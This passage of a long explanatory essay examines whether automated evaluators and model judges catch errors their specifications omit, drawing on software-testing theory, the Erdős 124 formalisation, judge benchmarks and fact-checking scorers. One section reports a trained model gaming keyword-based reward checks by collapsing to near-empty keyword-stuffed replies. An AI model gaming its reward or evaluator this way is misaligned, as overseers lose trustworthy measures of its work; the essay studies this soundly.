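# Can automated evaluators detect errors their specifications omit?

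## What an evaluator checks, and the argument that it inherits the gaps in its specification

An automated evaluator is a procedure that takes an output, such as code, a mathematical proof or a reply to a customer, and returns a verdict or score without a person having to read it. Programmers have used evaluators for decades in the form of test suites. Companies that build language models now use them on a much larger scale, to compare models and to produce the reward signal for training them.

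Some evaluators are rule-based checkers, which are fixed programs such as a set of unit tests, a comparison with a stored answer, or a word count. Others are model judges, which are language models prompted or trained to give the verdict, often with a rubric (a list of criteria that may carry different weights). The specification is whatever either kind of evaluator is given to check against (the tests, the answer key, the rubric, the instructions).

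A requirement is anything an output must satisfy to do the task properly, whether or not anyone wrote it down. A specification gap is a requirement missing from the specification. Gaps occur because people forget some requirements and leave out others that seem too obvious to write down. There is a short argument that an evaluator cannot catch an error that falls into such a gap. The argument is valid, but its main premise is true of some evaluators and doubtful for others.

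### A refund email

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer customers who want to return goods. Before each email goes out, a rule-based checker confirms that it has at most 120 words and contains the customer's order number and the word "refund". The shop allows 30 days for returns, but an email that tells a customer she has 14 days passes all three tests. If she is on day 20 and believes the email, she will not send the item back.

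The shop has a specification gap because the correct refund period is a requirement that the three tests do not cover. The email is a missed error, which is an output that violates a requirement but that the evaluator passes. The checker can also raise a false alarm by rejecting a good output. For example, an email that promises to "return your money in full" may be good, but the checker will reject it because it lacks one required word.

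The word "omission" can mean two things here. A content omission is information missing from the output, such as an email that never mentions the refund period. A specification gap is a test missing from the shop's list. Either can occur without the other. The email that says "14 days" has no content omission, but no test covers its error. If the shop added a test for the phrase "30 days", the checker would catch an email that left out the refund period, which would then be a content omission without a specification gap.

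### Missed errors and false alarms

Among the emails the model might write, let *R*, the required set, contain those that do the task, and let *A*, the accepted set, contain those that the evaluator passes. A perfect evaluator would have *A* = *R*. Missed errors are the emails in *A* but not in *R*, and false alarms are the emails in *R* but not in *A*.

Two rates measure an evaluator's errors on a given set of outputs. Sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs that it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. Suppose the shop's staff read 200 emails and find that 10 lack the order number, 30 give the wrong refund period, and the other 160 are acceptable. The checker flags the 10 but none of the 30, so its sensitivity is 10/40, or 25%. It also rejects 8 acceptable emails that avoid the word "refund", so its specificity is 152/160, or 95%.

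Now reverse the mix, with 30 emails lacking the order number and 10 giving the wrong period. The same checker has a sensitivity of 75%. Nothing about it has improved. If each faulty email has one kind of error, sensitivity is a weighted average,

sensitivity = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + … ,

where *p*ⱼ is the share of faulty outputs with error *j* and *s*ⱼ is the evaluator's sensitivity to that error. For the wrong refund period *s*ⱼ is zero in both collections. A respectable overall figure can therefore sit on top of a kind of error that gets through every single time, and the figure will drop without warning when that kind becomes more common.

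### The argument

Write the specification as a list of criteria *c*₁ to *c*ₖ, each of which takes a value for any output *x*. For the refund email there are three, one per test. The argument's premise is that the verdict depends on the output only through these values:

*V*(*x*) = *g*(*c*₁(*x*), …, *c*ₖ(*x*)),

where *g* is whatever rule turns the values into a verdict. It follows that two outputs which agree on every criterion get the same verdict. Take an acceptable email that passes, and change "30 days" to "14 days". The number of words is the same as before, the order number is still there, and so is the word "refund". The faulty email must pass because the good one did.

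The rule *g* makes almost no difference here, whether it requires every test to pass or compares a weighted sum of points with a threshold. A stricter rule that rejects the 14-day email also rejects the otherwise identical 30-day email, so the shop gets a false alarm with each error it catches. If the verdict is partly random, the two emails have the same probability of passing, and a majority vote over ten runs will not separate them. The evaluator needs a criterion on which the two emails differ.

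However, this conclusion covers only errors that don't change the result of any check, and some errors the specification omits do change one. If the model mixes up two customers, the email may have both the wrong refund period and the wrong order number, and the checker will reject it because of the order number. An evaluator can therefore reject some outputs containing errors that nobody told it to look for, but it would be unwise to rely on this. Once the shop has fixed the mix-ups, the remaining emails with the wrong refund period will have no other error for the checker to detect.

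For a rule-based checker, the premise holds by construction. The program computes certain values from the text and bases its verdict on them, and anyone who can read the source code can list those values. A model judge takes the entire email as input, including the "14", and its verdict can in principle depend on any word. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) make this argument about rubrics in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, writing that an evaluator "cannot apply a criterion absent from its rubric". That is true to the extent that a judge keeps to its rubric, and whether a given judge does so has to be tested by experiment.

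The same paper gives some idea of how large the gaps in a rubric can be. It compares rubrics written by a language model with rubrics written by senior professionals for due diligence, the review of documents that precedes a corporate deal. On four held-out tasks, each with 58 to 73 expert criteria, the model's full pool of candidate criteria covered 87.6% of the expert criteria, but that pool is too big to use as it stands. When the system had to choose 60 criteria without seeing the expert rubric, the 60 it chose covered only 34.9%, so a judge that kept strictly to them would have had no instruction to check about two thirds of the experts' requirements. These figures deserve some caution because there were only four tasks, a model decided which criteria matched without human review, and two of the three authors work at Intapp, which sells software to law and finance firms.

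### The oracle problem in software testing

Software testers met this difficulty long before anyone used a language model as a judge. Testing a program requires an input and a way to tell whether the output is right. William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" for the latter in 1978. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* examined programs that have no oracle, or whose oracle takes too much effort to use. Such programs are common because people often write a program to find an answer they don't know.

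One remedy Weyuker described is the pseudo-oracle, a second program written separately for the same task. The tester runs both programs on the same input and compares the results. If they disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both programmers may have worked from the same incomplete description. But the method can still reveal gaps in that description, because two programmers who have to guess at an unstated requirement may guess differently and produce programs that disagree.

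In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) reviewed 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. They compare a real oracle *D* with a ground truth *G*, an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer. *D* is sound if everything it accepts is right (*A* lies inside *R*), so it misses no errors. It is complete if it accepts everything that is right (*R* lies inside *A*), so it raises no false alarms. Barr and colleagues add that an oracle cannot in general be both, and that nobody can know *G* except in trivial cases. If the shop could write down all of *R*, it would use that as its specification, and the specification would have no gaps.

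The survey uses the example of a program that squares its input. A formal specification can cover every case by requiring that the output equal the square of the input, while a test suite covers only the cases it includes. A suite that checks only that 0 gives 0 and 2 gives 4 would also accept a program that doubles its input. The gap here is the untested inputs, and the same kind of gap leads test suites to accept wrong patches to real software.

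The implicit oracle is one apparent exception to the inheritance argument in this literature. It detects faults that are faults in nearly any program, such as a crash, so the tester need not write anything about the particular program under test. But "the program must not crash" is itself a criterion, written once for all programs. Generic criteria like this fill some gaps with little effort, though they would not catch an error in the refund period.

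According to Barr and colleagues, the last resort when no automated oracle is adequate is a human, who may know informal expectations and norms in the field that no document contains. Much of the appeal of a model judge is the hope that it could take over this role.

### Proofs of correctness

Testing runs a program on some inputs. Program verification is more ambitious, because researchers prove mathematically that the program will meet its specification on every input. A debate in the 1980s was about why even such a proof does not rule out missed errors.

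On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported that a large contingent of Soviet missiles was on its way. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that there is no reason to think a proof of correctness would have changed anything. The designers had not thought of the moon, so their specification would have omitted it, and a proof that the program met that specification would still have succeeded.

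Smith also gives a smaller example. A programmer wants a program that factors a number *C*, so she specifies that it should return two numbers *A* and *B* whose product is *C*. She writes the program and proves that it meets the specification. Then she tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The proof is correct, since 1 times 14 is 14, but she forgot to specify that neither number may be 1. After she adds that condition, a program that returns −1 and −14 still meets the specification.

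According to Smith, the proof establishes that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible. He proposes to call this "relative consistency" and to drop the word "correctness". He says there is no theory of a second relation, between the specification and the world in which the program will run. Simulations do not help with this, because a simulation rests on a model of the world, and the people who drew up the model may have left out the same things the specification omits.

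Smith doubts that even a more careful author could write a specification with no gaps, and gives the example of ordering a refrigerator from an outside supplier. The contract specifies that the refrigerator must keep a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, use no more than 200 watts, hold half a cubic metre, and so on. It does not specify that the refrigerator must be more solid than a plastic bag, or that it must not fling projectiles when someone opens the door. The list of such conditions is endless. Contracts between people still work because both parties use common sense to interpret them.

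He still sees some value in formal specifications. Writing one forces the programmer to spell out assumptions, and programmers find many bugs while trying to construct the proof, even though the finished proof does not identify them. The same is probably true of rubrics. Someone listing what a refund email needs may well think of the refund period.

Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, went further and argued that no proof can guarantee how a program running on a machine will behave. He accepted that an algorithm can be proved correct deductively, because it is a logical structure, but a running program is part of a causal system. Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues (1989) responded with *Editorial Process Verification*, a furious letter with ten signatories. They accused him of attacking a straw man, saying that researchers in the field did not claim to offer absolute guarantees and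 had often set out the limits of their proofs carefully. Fetzer replied that Hoare and Dijkstra had claimed such guarantees. He also distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but is not conclusive.

The two sides were close on the point that matters for evaluators, since neither held that a proof establishes more than its premises contain. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer, later wrote in a column that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" (quoted by egdaylight on a blog about the history of computing). Smith expressed the same view in almost the same words. Fetzer was worried about a different problem, the step from program to machine, which would remain even if the specification were perfect.

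### A correct proof of a different statement

Mathematics offers the clearest example because the evaluator there makes almost no mistakes. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and a program can check every step of a Lean proof. If the check succeeds, the proof almost certainly establishes the formal statement it is meant to prove. The check does not show whether that statement is the one mathematicians had in mind.

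The question came up in November 2025 over a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 on a website that collects his open problems. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat server, Nguyễn (2025) passed on the news that the company Harmonic's system, Aristotle, had proved it in Lean without help. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that, before everyone got carried away, somebody who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was right, because he had the impression that there was an issue with it.

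Aristotle proved the following statement, as given in cameronfreer's *Erdős Problem 124 (Solved Variant)*, a separate Lean formalisation of the result. If the bases *d*₁, …, *d*ₖ are each at least 2 and the fractions 1/(*d*ᵢ − 1) add up to at least 1, then every natural number is a sum of *k* numbers, one for each base, each of which has only the digits 0 and 1 when written in its base. For example, if there are two bases and both are 3, the fractions add up to ½ + ½ = 1, and 5 can be written as 4 + 1, which are 11 and 1 in base 3.

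The conjecture that remains open is similar, but it does not allow the last digit to be 1, and it adds a condition on the greatest common divisor of the bases. The example with two 3s shows why the two changes go together. Without a last digit of 1, both numbers are multiples of 3, so their sum is too, and it cannot be 5. The condition on the divisor excludes bases like these, and the remaining problem is harder.

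The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, attributed the difference to a key hypothesis that Erdős had omitted. Without it, Tao explained, the problem follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left the hypothesis out of two of them. Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who ran the system, said he believed the formalisation was faithful to the conjecture as the website stated it, and somewhat stronger. So the gap was already in the English statement before it was translated into Lean, and nobody had noticed it until the system found the easy proof.

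Whether the proof is a missed error depends on what one puts in *R*. The proof answers the problem as Erdős wrote it in those two papers, but it does not settle the conjecture that number theorists still regard as open. Smith had raised this difficulty too, with a chain of people that runs from citizens who want peace, through a defence department that wants weapons, to a technician who has to write a program that responds to a difference in voltage. If correctness means doing what somebody intended, one has to say whose intention matters. Defining a requirement as something the task needs leaves this open, so in a real audit somebody must decide it before anyone can count errors.

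In later practice, people check that the formal statement matches the original problem, which the machine cannot do. Checking proofs in ordinary language takes a lot of expert labour, so Epoch AI, a research institute that runs AI benchmarks, chose Lean for a benchmark of 68 open Erdős conjectures that it announced in 2026. A program called Comparator decides whether a submitted proof is valid. Epoch AI took the formal statements for 50 of the conjectures from an open library maintained by Google DeepMind. It generated the other 18 automatically, and Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős problems website, reviewed each of these to check that it matched the original problem.

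### What a model judge can add

The missile alarm at Thule did no harm because the people who met to assess it did not believe it. They knew that international tension was low, that the warning system was new, and that Khrushchev was in New York. None of this was in the radar system's specification, but the officers used it to catch an error the specification did not cover. A model acting as a judge might also use outside knowledge to catch such errors.

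Smith remarked in 1985 that computer programs had no common sense. Language models have since been trained on a good deal of text written by people who have it, and a current model would very likely object to a refrigerator made out of a plastic bag. A model judging the refund email would probably also flag a refund period of 14 minutes. But 14 days is a normal refund period, so the model can't tell from general knowledge that this shop allows 30.

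To do that, the judge needs a source document, in this case the shop's returns policy. It could then compare the email with the policy line by line and find the discrepancy even if no item in the rubric mentions refund periods. The policy becomes part of the specification by the definition above, but the practical difference is considerable because nobody at the shop had to foresee which line of the policy an email would get wrong.

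When the output is code, a judge with the right tools can write and run tests that were not in the original suite, and it does not always need to know the correct answer. For example, the sine of π − *x* equals the sine of *x*, so a sine program that returns different values for the two has a fault. Testers call such properties metamorphic relations. Each relation is a new criterion that catches only the faults that break it, so a program that returned zero for every input would pass the sine test.

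The easiest step is to end the prompt with an open question, such as "Is anything else wrong with this email?". The argument assumes that the verdict depends only on the listed criteria, which is no longer true when the prompt includes such a question. It is uncertain how much a judge will find when asked this, and missing content tends to be harder to notice than errors on the page.

A serious objection to all of these proposals is that a judge that goes beyond its specification applies a standard nobody has approved. For example, it might flag an email for not containing an apology when nobody has decided whether the shop requires one. Each extra rejection removes an output from *A*, which is an improvement if the output was outside *R* and a loss if it was inside. We can't tell which from the rejection alone.

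Suppose the shop goes back to the first mix of 200 emails, with 30 wrong refund periods, and adds a model judge that has the returns policy and the open question. The judge finds 25 of the 30, raising sensitivity from 25% to 87.5%. It also flags another 40 emails that were fine, so specificity falls from 95% to 70%. The shop now has 83 flagged emails, of which 35 are faulty. The trade may be worthwhile, since a customer who misses her refund could cost the shop more than a second look at an email. But the shop can work this out only because its staff read all 200 emails. Without their labels, it would see 83 flags and could not tell whether the judge was catching errors or flagging acceptable choices about customer service.

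Testers draw the same lesson about their own oracles. In *OASIs*, Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues describe a tool that generates test cases to find correct behaviour that the oracle rejects, and plants small faults in the program to find wrong behaviour that the oracle accepts. A human tester then uses the results to improve the oracle, and the process repeats.

The reply shows that a judge's extra verdicts need a check of their own before anyone relies on them. It does not show that an evaluator cannot detect what its specification omits. For a model judge, that claim is empirical and may turn out false. The reply is also limited because nobody approved the gap either; the shop never considered whether a wrong refund period was acceptable. One sensible policy is to treat the judge's extra objections as suggestions. For example, a member of staff could read the one about the 14 days, look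 up the returns policy, and add a fourth test to the checker.

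## Instructions and facts: constraints that need understanding or outside information

The refund checker counts words because a program can do that with little computation and almost no mistakes. Benchmarks of instruction following, which test whether a language model keeps to the constraints in a prompt, also began with constraints that a program can check. The best known is IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues released in 2023. Its 541 prompts ask for poems, essays, blog posts and similar texts. Each prompt sets one to three of these constraints, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword, or a number of words in capital letters.

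Later benchmarks added constraints on tone, content and fact, which a program can't check by counting, and used model judges to assess them. Comparisons with human labels show that these judges miss many errors even when their instructions state the requirement. An omission from the specification is therefore only one reason these judges miss errors.

### An email that passes every count

Suppose a prompt in the style of IFEval asks for an email that explains how to send back a pair of boots. The email must have at least 30 words, use the word "refund" at least twice, and contain at least one word in capital letters. A model writes this:

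> Thank you for writing to us about your refund. We love hearing from customers and we hope you enjoy the sunny weather this week. A refund is a wonderful thing. HAVE a lovely day!

The email passes the automated check because it has 34 words, uses "refund" twice and puts HAVE in capitals, but it doesn't tell the customer where to send the boots. The word "refund" repeated thirty times, once in capitals, would also have passed.

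IFEval was designed to measure whether a model follows constraints, not how well it does the task. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues for separating the two, since a response can be accurate without complying or comply without being accurate. On that view, leaving task quality out of the score is harmless as long as nobody treats the score as an assessment of the whole email. But a developer who uses the same checks as a training reward does treat it that way.

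In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on IFTrain, a public dataset whose reward comes from checks like IFEval's. By step 180 the reward had reached its maximum of 1.0, and the median response to held-out prompts had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390 the median was 18 words. Some responses contained little except the required keywords, and later ones had empty headings or a single phrase repeated at length. Over the first 180 steps, the model's IFEval score rose from 0.712 to 0.764, while its score on AdvancedIF, a benchmark with expert-written rubrics, fell from 0.392 to 0.374.

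The same model did not collapse when the team trained it on their own dataset, where most of the reward depends on content requirements checked by a model judge. The team works at AI21 Labs, a developer of language models, and was comparing its own dataset with someone else's. Its prompts also ask for whole documents, which invites longer answers, but the model again did not collapse when the team repeated the training with prompts in IFEval's format. The content requirements are therefore the most likely explanation, although the topics of the prompts still differed.

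### Constraints of meaning

An evaluator has to understand the email to check a requirement such as "explain how to return the boots". How often is a model judge right when someone has written the requirement out for it?

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 judges on 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 language models. When an instruction came with a checking script, the team used the script to determine the correct labels. Otherwise, two annotators from a pool of 22 college students judged every constraint independently, and an inspector settled their disagreements. The responses met about three quarters of the constraints.

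The paper scores each judge on the violated constraints with F1, the harmonic mean of the judge's sensitivity (the share of violations it flags) and the share of its flags that are correct. A fresh group of annotators scored 0.744 against the final labels. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model, scored 0.681, GPT-5.1 scored 0.610, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.496 and the small Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.151. Gemini 3 Pro and the annotators were nearly level on constraints that the response had met, at 0.909 and 0.923, so the weakness is mostly in finding violations.

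These judges were given a checklist of the constraints, so the specification always included the requirement. They did better on numbers and format than on style or what the paper calls situation, which requires understanding the social context. They also fell furthest behind people there. Some of this probably reflects cases with no clear answer, since the annotators' own first-round agreement was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

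Wen and colleagues also had the judges rank responses and measured the correlation with the human ranking. Taking a majority vote over seven runs helped a little, raising the correlation from 0.422 to 0.484 for GLM-4.6 but only from 0.285 to 0.298 for Qwen-3-32B. Removing the checklist changed GLM-4.6's correlation by more, lowering it from 0.422 to 0.270, and lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.572 to 0.513. This comparison is imperfect because the judges without a checklist compared whole responses in pairs. Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, paid for the annotation.

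Overall accuracy can hide these problems. For *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), people labeled 653 constraints across 141 instructions, marking 555 as satisfied, 33 as partly satisfied and 65 as violated. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the seven models, agreeing with the human label on 85.8% of constraints. An evaluator that marked every constraint as satisfied would have agreed on 85.0%.

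If each of the three labels counts equally, however, the evaluator that always answers "yes" would have an average F1 of about 0.31, while the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 0.637. Judges recognised satisfied constraints well, violated ones less well, and partly satisfied ones by far the worst, labelling the last group as satisfied more often than as partial.

Lee and colleagues also sort the constraints into eight types by what a judge must do to verify them. Of the 717 type labels (some constraints have two), 171, or 24%, are for particular words, numbers or format, the types a program can check most easily. The rest concern such things as tone, the kind of text, required information, and whether the content is correct. A checker limited to words, numbers and format would miss most of what these instructions ask for.

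*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for judges. It paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and had strong models write one answer that satisfied each constraint and one that violated it. Four judges recognised between 98.1% and 98.8% of the violations. But the models broke these rules on purpose, and a model told to break a rule tends to break it plainly, whereas a model that tries to comply is more likely to fall slightly short. The study also excluded constraints on content and constraints on which three judges often disagreed, and those three were among the four judges it then tested. The result is good evidence that judges can spot a flagrant breach of a clear rule, but it is little guide to how well they detect partial failures like those in MCJudgeBench.

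### The whole response or the relevant part

The amount of text a judge receives makes a surprising difference. Goldstein and colleagues collected 305 criterion-response pairs, of which human annotators found 227 acceptable and 78 faulty. The criteria concerned content, tables, lists and code in a long document. In one setting, the judge received the full prompt, the complete document and one criterion. In the other, it received a short request for one section and only the passage that the criterion governs.

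Gemma-4-31B flagged 10 of the 78 faulty responses when it had the complete document and 33 when it had only the relevant part, so its sensitivity rose from 13% to 42%. Its specificity fell only slightly, from 98.7% to 97.4%. Qwen2.5-32B went from flagging 4 faulty responses to flagging 49, but it also rejected 96 of the 227 acceptable ones, up from 22, so much of its gain came from becoming stricter overall.

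Goldstein and colleagues conclude that a judge given a long document mostly fails to locate the relevant passage. This is plausible, but they shortened the request along with the document, so the long list of other constraints in the full prompt may also have distracted the judge. The judge had the criterion and the text it applied to in both settings, yet even in the better setting Gemma passed 45 of the 78 faulty responses.

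### Supported by a source, or true and current

For most of the constraints above, a judge needs only the prompt and the response, but checking facts often requires outside information. For example, one constraint in the benchmark by Purpura and colleagues requires product names, features and prices to be accurate and up to date on the day the model writes the text. A judge can't tell from an advertisement alone whether the price changed last week.

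Lee and colleagues call the two requirements faithfulness and factuality. A faithful response agrees with the material supplied with the task, and a factual response agrees with facts outside that material. When the material is wrong or out of date, a response can meet one requirement and fail the other. Suppose the online shop shortened its refund period from 30 days to 21 on September 1, but its judge still has the August policy. The judge passes an email that falsely promises 30 days, because the email matches that policy. It wrongly flags an email that gives the correct 21 days.

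Many evaluators, called attribution evaluators, check only whether a source document fully supports a claim. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five of them on 11 collections of human-labeled claims, drawn from summaries, answers to questions and similar texts. The best two, GPT-4-turbo and a smaller model called Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), at 76.2% and 77.4%, but they disagreed a good deal about which claims were unsupported. On five of 14 datasets (the 11 collections, with one split into its four parts), both models flagged fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged.

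Companies often use such an evaluator to estimate how frequently a system makes unsupported claims, and here the errors did not cancel out. On one set of summaries, where all five evaluators had a balanced accuracy of 68% to 72%, GPT-4-turbo's estimate for one system was 12.9 percentage points below the human figure, while two other evaluators overestimated the rates. When a single unsupported claim was enough to count a whole summary as faulty, the gap widened, and GPT-4-turbo's estimates were up to 29.8 points too low. On another collection, the evaluators consistently overestimated the rate. Someone with a new dataset and no human labels can't tell whether the estimate will be too high or too low.

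Godbole and Jia found that in summaries and long answers, the evaluators caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most wording with the source. An example would be a sentence copied from the returns policy with "30" changed to "14". The evaluators also too often rejected supported claims that were worded very differently from the source.

Some false alarms arose because evaluators that can't take in a long document split it into pieces and check whether any single piece supports the claim. If a claim combines a fact from the first page with one from the ninth, no single piece will support it. When Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B was limited to pieces of 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), it accepted 6% fewer claims on average. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well do better, but for any model, whether a document supports a claim is a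 different question from whether the claim is true.

### Documents that are no longer in force

An out-of-date returns policy is a small example of a problem lawyers and engineers face constantly. An answer may quote a regulation correctly and still be wrong because a later regulation replaced it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether judges detect this kind of error.

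The study began with Indian rules on rooftop solar power, but the answer key failed the study's own quality checks, so the paper reports that part only as a descriptive case study. The main experiment uses internet technical standards, known as RFCs. Their publisher keeps an index of which standard replaced which, and on what date, so the correct answers need no human annotation.

The authors drew 48 replacements from the index. Each question asks which document specifies some topic as of a given date, and the answer cites one document. For every replacement they wrote a faulty answer that cites the old document after its replacement, along with three correct answers as matched controls:

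- One cites the new document.
- One cites the old document, but for a date before the new one existed. A judge that objects to anything old will wrongly flag it.
- One cites an older document from a different pair, which a newer document updated but did not replace. The authors call this a decoy, and a judge that objects whenever a newer document on the same subject exists will wrongly flag it.

The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, without the sentences that state the replacement. It counted as catching the fault only if it gave the right reason, that the cited document had a replacement. A pilot showed that the controls were necessary. The model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 controls, which were answers that cited an old document for a date when it was still in force.

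In the main experiment, four judges checked texts containing 48 faults. From the texts alone, GPT-5.5 caught 46, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43, Claude Opus 4.5 37 and Gemma 4 26B 31. When the judges also received a line from the publisher's record giving the status of the cited document, all four caught 47 or 48. A simple automated lookup in the record catches all 48 by construction, so the judges added nothing to the record on these faults.

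Real records have gaps. To imitate this, the study removed 24 of the 48 links from the record, which then listed those 24 replaced documents as in force. The lookup catches none of these faults. A judge could still have caught them, because it had the same two abstracts as before. The table shows how many of the 24 faults each judge caught, first from the texts alone and then with the damaged record presented in four ways.

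| Judge | Texts alone | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled an unverified note | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

When the damaged record listed the old document as "in force", every judge did worse than with no record, and none caught a fault it had missed from the texts alone. In nearly all the misses, the judge passed the answer without comment. The drop recurred with a second random selection of links removed. It also occurred with the accurate wording "no replacement recorded".

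Shah and colleagues say they cannot tell why the judges behaved this way. Trusting an official-looking record is defensible when nothing suggests that it is incomplete. The record also helped GPT-5.5 avoid false alarms, which fell from 8 of the 48 decoys with the texts alone to none with the record. The warning about incompleteness restored its catches but also brought back 8 false alarms. The model seems to have gone back to relying on the texts alone, when ideally it would have weighed them against the record.

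The original reply format had no option for reporting that the record and the texts disagree. When a follow-up added one, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 faults, so it had apparently detected many of the conflicts it had not reported before. The other three judges chose it three times or fewer. An evaluator may therefore detect a problem that its reply format gives it no way to report, though on this evidence that depends a lot on the model.

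The test covered only 36 different links across the two selections, with one run per prompt. Replacements among these standards also tend to look like the originals. In the 15 pairs whose titles differed, Gemma caught only 2 faults from the texts alone and Claude caught 7. Judges could do considerably worse on legal material, where an amendment may look nothing like the contract it changes. An AI assistant built on models from the developer of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test software and drafted the plan, but the correct answers come from the publisher's index.

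### True facts that mislead together

Each answer in that experiment makes one claim. For longer texts, a common method is to split the text into short statements and check them one by one. *FActScore* (2023) introduced an influential version for biographies. A language model breaks the biography into atomic facts, each with a single piece of information, and an evaluator checks every fact against a source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts with support:

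*S*(*x*) = (*v*(*a*₁) + … + *v*(*a*ₙ)) / *n* ,

where *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the facts and *v* is 1 for a supported fact and 0 otherwise. This has the form that the inheritance argument requires. Any two texts that break into the same facts get the same score, whatever the difference between them as wholes.

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives an example. Wikipedia has articles on more than one Dick Hanley, including a swimmer. A paragraph that mixes their lives describes a man who never existed, but each fact in it is true of some Dick Hanley. The paragraph scores 100% because the evaluator finds support for every fact and doesn't check whether they all concern the same person.

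The order of events can mislead in the same way. Suppose the shop refused a customer's refund on Monday and she complained in public on Wednesday. An account that puts the complaint first makes the refusal look like revenge, although both events happened. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) calls such texts montage-style lies and finds existing fine-grained evaluators poorly equipped to detect them. It proposes adding a criterion for chronology by separating events from descriptive facts and comparing the order of events in the text with that in the source. An account with the right chronology could still mislead by leaving out that the customer had returned a different pair of boots.

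*FActScore* acknowledges much of this, warning that the method may not suit texts with implicit deception and that a response can omit something it should have mentioned even when every fact in it is supported. Such an omission does not lower the score, because the formula counts only facts that the response states. The consequences are more serious in clinical notes than in biographies.

The splitting step can also lose claims that are in the text. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that a successor, SAFE, added a filter for irrelevant claims, which critics said also removed many claims worth checking. Those critics then proposed VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes a faster evaluator of the same type, which its first author checked on 21 test instances. In about 29% of them, the evaluator missed at least one claim,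 and in half of those cases it extracted claims only from the last few sentences. The sample is tiny, but in those cases an error in an earlier sentence would have gone unchecked.

### Telling the causes of a missed error apart

A missed error can have three causes. The criterion may be absent, as with the boots email, where no check covered the return instructions. The judge may lack information, as when it has the August policy and no way to learn about the September change. Or the judge may have both the criterion and the information and still err, as Gemma did when it saw one criterion and only the passage it applied to.

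A specification has a gap only when a criterion is absent. The returns policy becomes part of the specification once the judge has it, but an outdated line in it is not a missing requirement, because the shop already requires its emails to give the current returns period. In the experiment on replaced documents, the judges' instructions listed replacement as a reason to object, so that criterion was not missing. The lookup failed for lack of information. The two abstracts gave the judges enough information to catch many of the same faults, but they did not use it, so those misses were errors of judgement.

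Some missed errors have two causes. A fact-by-fact evaluator's instructions don't include checking whether the paragraph about Dick Hanley describes a single man. The evaluator also receives each fact without the surrounding paragraph, so adding that check would not help unless it received the paragraph too.

Changing what the judge receives and rerunning it on the same outputs is a more reliable way to find the cause of a missed error than reading the judge's explanation. The explanation may not reveal the cause, particularly when the judge passes an answer without comment. Suppose the shop's judge flags 2 of the 30 emails with a wrong refund period. It flags 3 when the instruction "check the refund period" is added, 18 when it is given the current policy instead, and 26 when it is given both. The 4 emails it still passes are the judge's own errors, the kind that studies of rubrics count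 as verification errors.

The other 24 detections are harder to attribute to either the instruction or the policy. If the staff add the instruction first, it appears to account for 1 detection and the policy for 23. If they add the policy first, it appears to account for 16 and the instruction for 8. Neither order is the right one, so the staff should report all four counts. They should also run the same four versions on acceptable emails, since a judge told to look for wrong refund periods may start flagging them in correct emails.

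## Software tests that pass incorrect patches

A test suite runs the code and compares the result with an expected value, which leaves little room for errors of judgement. When a wrong program passes, it is usually because no test covers the fault. Benchmarks for coding agents (language models that can search a program's files, edit them and run commands) therefore give fairly direct evidence about specification gaps. Researchers have examined one of these benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, in unusual detail. Its tests pass many incorrect patches and reject some correct ones, and attempts to catch more of the incorrect patches can cause more correct ones to be rejected.

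### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

The benchmark has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a reported problem (an issue) that a developer fixed with a pull request, a proposed change that maintainers review before merging it. The agent receives the issue text and the code as it was before the fix. It has to write a patch, a set of edits to the code, without seeing the tests.

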